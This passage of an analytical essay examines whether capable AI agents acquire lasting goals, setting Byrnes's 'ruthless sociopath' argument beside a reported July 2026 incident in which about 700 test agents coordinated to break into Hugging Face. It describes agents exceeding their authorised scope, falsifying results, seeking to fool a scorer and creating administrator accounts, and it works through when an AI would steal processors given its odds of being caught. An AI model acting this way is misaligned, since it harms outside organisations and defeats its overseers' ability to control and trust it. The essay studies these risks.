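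The third experiment is closer to the case of the agent that needs more processors. A second model scores how closely the AI's reasoning resembles the research style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and developers train the AI on that score. MacDermott expects the AI to overlook some effective approaches as a result. Gillen replies that after six months the AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas. It could then ask other researchers how they get theirs and practise imitating them. It would hold on to the style much more firmly if it valued the style for its own sake.

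In the end, Gillen agreed that training can give an AI many influences on its behaviour besides its goals, and said he should have conceded this earlier. He and MacDermott still disagree about whether those influences last when they interfere with a goal.

Gillen's point about problems with one solution applies to the processors too. If the AI can shrink its experiments or ask its employer for more machines, its reluctance to steal barely hinders the project and may well last. The pressure to steal is greatest when the project can't succeed without the extra processors. His argument therefore gives the strongest reason to expect theft on the hardest projects, where a very capable AI would be most valuable.

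### How much a useful agent has to reflect

Gillen guessed that MacDermott would respond by training the AI not to reflect much, which would make it slightly less capable. A commenter on *Context-dependent consequentialism* had long thought of language models in a similar way. Such an AI would reason about consequences well enough to be useful, but it would not spontaneously notice conflicts in its instructions and overhaul its values to resolve them. The commenter compared it to an accountant who works for the Nazis for decades and thinks only about the accounts.

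Gillen doubted that anyone could find such a middle way. He asked for a task on which an AI would be far more useful than people but would never have to fail and rethink its whole strategy. The commenter conceded that the accountant was a weak example, and suggested blocking only the highest level of reflection. The AI could then reconsider an experiment, or even a strategy, but not the limits it worked within. Gillen accepted that someone with a deep understanding of the AI's internals might achieve this. He did not expect ordinary training to do it, because the block would have to hold after six months of work on a nearly impossible problem, while it kept the AI from finding the solution.

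*Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* raises the same concern. It says that most alignment work doesn't try to produce values that survive an AI's reflection on them, and that this is probably the most sensible approach. But it argues that long tasks require an ability it calls "stepping back", which could undermine this approach.

In a discussion of *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*, one participant suggests that an agent can be useful if it notices small mistakes quickly, even if it is slow to notice large ones. Suppose an AI makes ten small mistakes a day. If it notices each one after five minutes, it wastes 50 minutes a day, but if it takes two hours, it wastes 20 hours. Suppose it also chooses a wrong overall approach once per six-month project. If it takes a month to realise this, it still has five months left.

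An AI could therefore do good research and rarely question its own restraint, but even that may be too often. If the AI is equally likely to question its restraint on any day, and takes two years on average to do so, it will do so during about 22 per cent of six-month projects. A company running a thousand of these projects could expect this in about 220 of them.

### Imitation or consequentialism

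In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a different reason to expect an AI that would take the processors. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a ruthless sociopath unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He means that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

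Byrnes argues that an AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, would not find the right actions by chance. He sees only two ways it could find them in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. The other is consequentialism, in which it searches for actions that will bring about what it wants.

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from the first stage of training, when they learn to imitate human writing by predicting it. In his view, they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not, but this doesn't apply to an AI that searches for actions. He says that people who have worked on planning programs, or on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, know from experience that these methods exploit whatever raises the score. A system designed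 to value human happiness might drug people to keep them happy, and one meant to learn that lying is bad might learn only that getting caught is bad.

Byrnes then argues that superintelligence will be ruthless whether or not it comes from language models. If language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and somebody will eventually build superintelligence by another method. If somebody does get them that far, it will be by making them draw fully on consequentialism. Byrnes thinks a new method is more likely. His model for it is humans, who invented science and industry with the same brains they had in Pleistocene Africa and without examples to copy.

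MacDermott's research AI resembles the imitator, since it does what researchers do. Gillen's resembles the consequentialist, but Gillen expects training on research to produce general planning, whereas Byrnes expects developers to abandon imitation because it can't make AI as capable as they want.

### Whether an AI could imitate restraint

People reason about consequences too, and most of them are not sociopaths. Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* therefore ask why an AI couldn't learn human restraint by imitation and keep it as reinforcement learning made it more capable. Byrnes accepts that people show an AI with such restraint is probably possible. He attributes human restraint to innate social instincts, and his research tries to explain how these arise in the brain. The commenters suggest that imitation might pass on the restraint even if nobody understands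 how it works.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a virtual world sealed off from outside help. He thinks models of the present kind could not invent new sciences there. To do so, models would need to keep adjusting their own networks as they learned, and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. They would need a standard to test ideas against, which he says would in effect be an objective. Over the centuries, this objective would gradually replace what the models had learned from people.

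One commenter hoped to prevent this by repeating the training that gives a model its character. If this made up a tenth of all new training, its share would not shrink, however long the box stayed shut. The commenter thought such methods were more than 50 per cent likely to produce well-behaved AI systems, but was less sure about superintelligence.

Byrnes called the idea interesting but doubted that it would work. A model learns from human writing that people who say they will be honest usually are, and character training relies on this connection. If everyone who promised honesty in that writing had lied in the next sentence, the same training would teach the model to lie. The further a model drifts from what people wrote, the less reason there is to trust the connection. Developers could have a fixed judge score the model's behaviour instead, but he expects a powerful learner to find ways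 to fool the judge.

His objection to character training seems stronger than the sealed box. A standard for testing ideas doesn't have to reward ruthlessness. If the models are doing mathematics, for example, they can test each proof with a program that checks its logic, and lying cannot make an invalid proof valid. The danger comes when a model can also pass the test by tampering with the program. Also, real developers would be outside the box and could look in long before a thousand years had passed.

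Another commenter asked how Byrnes knew that there were only two routes to impressive feats. Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also produce them, but said that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't rule out other approaches. The same commenter argued that the pressures that made people trustworthy could also make AI trustworthy. People are good at reading one another, the commenter said, so someone who exploited friends whenever it was safe would do badly in the long run, and developers can examine an AI far more closely than people can examine each other. Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy any behaviour that benefits it, and that developers who penalised an AI in training for the thoughts they saw inside it would be teaching it to hide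 them.

Byrnes did name a result that would count against his view. He would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained an AI by reinforcement learning alone, with no human writing to imitate, and it turned out not to be psychopathic.

### Agents that stop when the task is done

The podcast host Liron told Byrnes in a 2026 interview that using coding agents had slightly changed his mind. He had expected that even an AI asked for a cup of coffee would go on to optimise the universe, but the agents he used worked for a while, then stopped and waited for the next command. Byrnes replied that he expects more powerful AI to come from a different method and to have a quite different disposition. He also admitted that the abilities of language models would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand.

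An agent that stops when it has finished isn't pursuing the task for ever, but its stopping is little evidence about what it would do before it finished. Liron's agents had no need to break into anything. The research AI might steal the processors in the third month and then, after six months, stop obediently too.

By June 2026 Byrnes agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would probably be badly misaligned unless somebody made a technical breakthrough. But he also thought the other side of the wider debate had good reasons to believe that existing methods make language models safe enough now and may well continue to do so. He wrote that present models are obedient in some contexts and defiant in others, which shows that future models might turn out to be badly misaligned but doesn't show that they will be.

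Byrnes also complained that researchers who work on language models assume somebody will get the models to build new knowledge indefinitely, and rarely ask what standard the models would learn from. One reader objected that enough reinforcement learning might produce a dangerous agent without any new method. Byrnes shared some of this concern, but pointed out that developers could still repair faulty training tasks or use less reinforcement learning. His confident prediction of ruthlessness therefore applies to systems that nobody had built when he made it.

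### Any means, for one task

Ruthlessness describes the means an AI will use to reach a goal, and it doesn't require the goal to last. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless AI systems to play chess and design chips. A chess program considers any legal move that might win, however many pieces it sacrifices, but when the game ends it does nothing to arrange another.

An AI with the general habit Gillen describes could seek processors for a different goal in each project, just as the maze agent wants whichever room its instructions name. To show that great ability leads to one lasting goal, Gillen still needs his separate claim that reflection makes changeable goals unstable. Even if that claim is false, the AI could still break into the server.

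| | Uses only the processors its employer provides | Takes any processors it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wants results only during the project | Does what it can, then turns to the next task | Breaks into the server, then loses interest when the project ends |
| Wants research results in every context | Looks for more research to do, but within its limits | Breaks into the server, and may resist a switch to other work |

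Of the two AIs willing to steal, the one with the temporary goal may be the more reckless. Suppose the project has a 60 per cent chance of success with the processors provided and a 90 per cent chance with the stolen ones. If the AI steals, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody catches it, in which case the project fails. An AI that cares only about this project steals, because theft raises its chance of success from 60 to 81 per cent.

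Suppose another AI also cares about 20 later projects, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, and would lose them all if somebody caught it. It can expect 12.6 successes if it behaves and about 11.6 if it steals, so it does not steal. It would steal only if its chance of getting caught were below about 2.3 per cent, whereas the AI with one project would steal at any chance below 33 per cent.

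The lasting goal restrains the second AI only because theft would help it on just one project. If it could keep the stolen processors and raise its chance of success to 90 per cent on all 21 projects, it too would steal whenever its chance of getting caught was below 33 per cent. If a company made its AI forget each project once it ended, the AI would have no reason to hoard processors for later projects, but it would also have no reason to worry about losing them.

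## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Each agent had one assignment that would end within days, so the case bears directly on whether agents need a lasting goal before they will do harm outside their task.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote the METR report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) also published a short summary under the same title.

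### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a secret piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with its usual cyber safeguards off to measure their full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

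Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the vulnerability did not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 had decided that its task had no solution, and on the evening of 8 July it left a request for help in a software store that all the agents used. Other agents replied, and over the next five days about 1,200 of them used the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt writes that within four hours they had a way to work out the flag for any task.

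They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but most of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past it.

### From a request for help to an attack

PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The newer agent became the main coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones. Others studied the scorer or looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. The agents gave one another vetoes over shared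 files and, after one accidentally posted as another, began to sign important messages cryptographically.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read private files, and that afternoon another agent took control of a server. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

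These were a small part of all the agents in the test. If OpenAI started at least 20,000, the 700 attackers made up at most 3.5 per cent. The others may have solved their tasks, given up or never found the board, so we can't infer that 90 per cent of all the agents would have joined if they had found the board.

Hägele and colleagues expected future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. The Hugging Face intrusion had features of both. Agents crashed their own runs, fought over shared files and made confident predictions from almost no evidence. But hundreds of them kept working towards the same goal for days, and their mistakes did not prevent a serious break-in.

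### What the agents wanted

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the motives each one expressed. Most agents expressed several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
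| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its source code. For about 30, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR's account fits the circumstances better, because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. They had a way to produce the flags but still needed to make a flag look honestly earned.

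These motives are inferences from what the agents wrote while reasoning. One of the two models that took part in the attack made the classifications, and METR did not check them in detail. The investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The evidence for the number of messages and the order of events is stronger, because the investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample of messages to the agents that sent them.

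The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details are an example of instrumental convergence on a small scale. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. They hoped to find something useful there, which they could then share with agents on other tasks.

Most of the agents had different programs to attack, but they had the same test, the same mistaken belief about the scorer and, in most cases, the same underlying model. A solution to one task would have helped only the agents assigned to it, whereas a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. This gave them a shared instrumental goal. But OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate, and copies of one model tend to reach similar conclusions. The reports don't separate these causes. Researchers could separate them by giving agents from different models, or with unrelated tests, access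 to the same board.

### Giving up their own tasks

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest, which a shared obstacle doesn't explain. To learn about the scorer, the group needed volunteers who would end their own runs early or damage the programs they had to attack. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant, but then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

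Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by a tenth of a percentage point each. An agent that values every pass equally would agree to the experiment, because it expects to lose 0.05 passes and gain 0.3, while an agent that cares only about its own result would refuse.

The volunteers may have kept their own goals. Many had already seen their flags and thought this disqualified them, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own when it judged the risk to its task too high. The agents may have adopted the group's goal when they found the board, which would mean their objective depended on the context. Or they may have cared about other agents' success all along and had no earlier chance to act on it.

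The agents showed little sign of self-preservation, one of the drives on Bostrom's list. Some accepted what one message called "permadeath". PHASEONE10841 kept the project going by passing its notes to another agent rather than by prolonging its own run.

### How they reasoned about the rules

Each agent had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability and a warning that other approaches would fail. METR doesn't describe a rule that mentioned other companies' systems, but agents still recognized that these were off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

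METR's checks of between 10 and 30 transcripts found that agents often said the behaviour was unintended, and that none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. This corrects an early impression from Fortune (2026), which reported in late July that the models were just completing a task and might not even have considered the work cheating.

The rule even seems to have given the agents a reason to deceive. They treated the warning as information about how the scorer would catch them, so they looked for ways to make a forbidden solution appear legitimate. Agents falsified results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test. An AI that sees a limit only as a condition for passing has a reason to satisfy whoever checks the limit, but not to respect it when nobody can check.

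A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and took no part. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen login details. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering. None of them told a human what was happening, and METR found at most six that considered it. The restraint was uneven, since agents that were willing to break into a company wouldn't send an email from an account they had no right to use.

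OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. This is strong evidence that the behaviour depended on context, and it resembles what happened when Google DeepMind clarified Gemini's instructions about shutdown.

If nothing else changed, a hundredfold drop would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the login details and the first way to read private files. But seven agents scattered among tens of thousands might never have found one another.

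### What outlasted each task

Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an agent that took its goal into other work. METR's data could hardly have shown one, because each agent had one task and stopped when it submitted an answer. The models did repeat the way they dealt with obstacles.

In May, during training, an agent could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to reach the internet without permission. Four days later, another agent left a note to ask whether anyone had a missing protein file. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software store for security reasons, which erased the messages. Within about two days, new agents had built two more message boards, and the agent that started the busier one didn't know that the other existed.

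The critic of the shutdown study predicted something close to this, arguing that an AI could find the same means again in every session without any lasting goal. But the model behind the July agents seems to have carried a habit from one task to the next. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, and that they probed their surroundings more often as one of the training runs went on. It also believes that training made them more likely to think of a message board.

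It might also have carried a goal, such as getting a high score on whatever test it was taking. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but the agents were trying to get a passing score, the kind of proxy Marklund and colleagues warn about. Like the maze agent, which wants whichever room its instructions name, such an AI could have one fixed goal or a new one each time. An AI that cared about its scores on all future tests would have a reason to prepare for them, for example by choosing easier tests or hiding tools for later runs. Agents did leave notes and tools that others could use, but most of these helped with tests already under way, so they don't show which kind of goal the agents had.

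Later agents could use what earlier ones had gained, even if they shared no goal. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. Replacing an agent, or even its model, therefore does not undo what it has done if later agents can still access its files.

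### Similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude got into the production systems of three organisations. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking tests similar to ExploitGym. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

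The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned behaviour much more often in a smaller set of tests. Cyber Daily quotes its finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. One model took 17 of the 19 actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of the behaviour to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

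We can't compare the two rates directly. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, from tests that should have been sealed off. AISI also counted failed attempts, and its *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately given its agents open internet access. AISI also hadn't told them explicitly what they must not do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knowingly went beyond their instructions.

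The incidents at Anthropic and AISI make it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack entirely on one unusual research model. But all three cases come from hacking tests, in which breaking into a computer is the assignment, so they are poor evidence about how often an agent would break into one while planning a holiday or writing a report.

### Why the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks that something outside the agents, rather than their own decision, probably ended their runs, but it doesn't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It announced the break-in three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

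Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided not to stop it. They did not connect their agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after it ended. By then agents had also gained extensive access to OpenAI's own research systems, and staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

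The agents did little to keep their access to Hugging Face, which someone could cite as evidence that temporary goals limit the damage. When their login details stopped working, some told the board and others waited. The main coordinator had treated Hugging Face's network as a possible route to the programs in the test. It seemed to drop this idea once other agents found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an attempt to keep control of the company for any purpose beyond the tests.

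Agents that wanted only to pass would behave this way. However, agents with larger ambitions would also have stopped when somebody ended their runs, and METR did not investigate whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the agents' goals kept the harm small. Hugging Face's defences and the sudden end of so many runs did at least as much to limit it.

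The incident is stronger evidence that an AI doesn't need a lasting goal to cause coordinated harm outside its task. About 700 agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their instructions, and many of them knew this was out of bounds. The only purpose anyone has shown they had was to pass a test. The attack wasn't a catastrophe, and Thorstad could fairly say that the agents sought only as much power as they thought the test required. But an AI with an equally short task could do far more damage if doing something irreversible helped to complete it.
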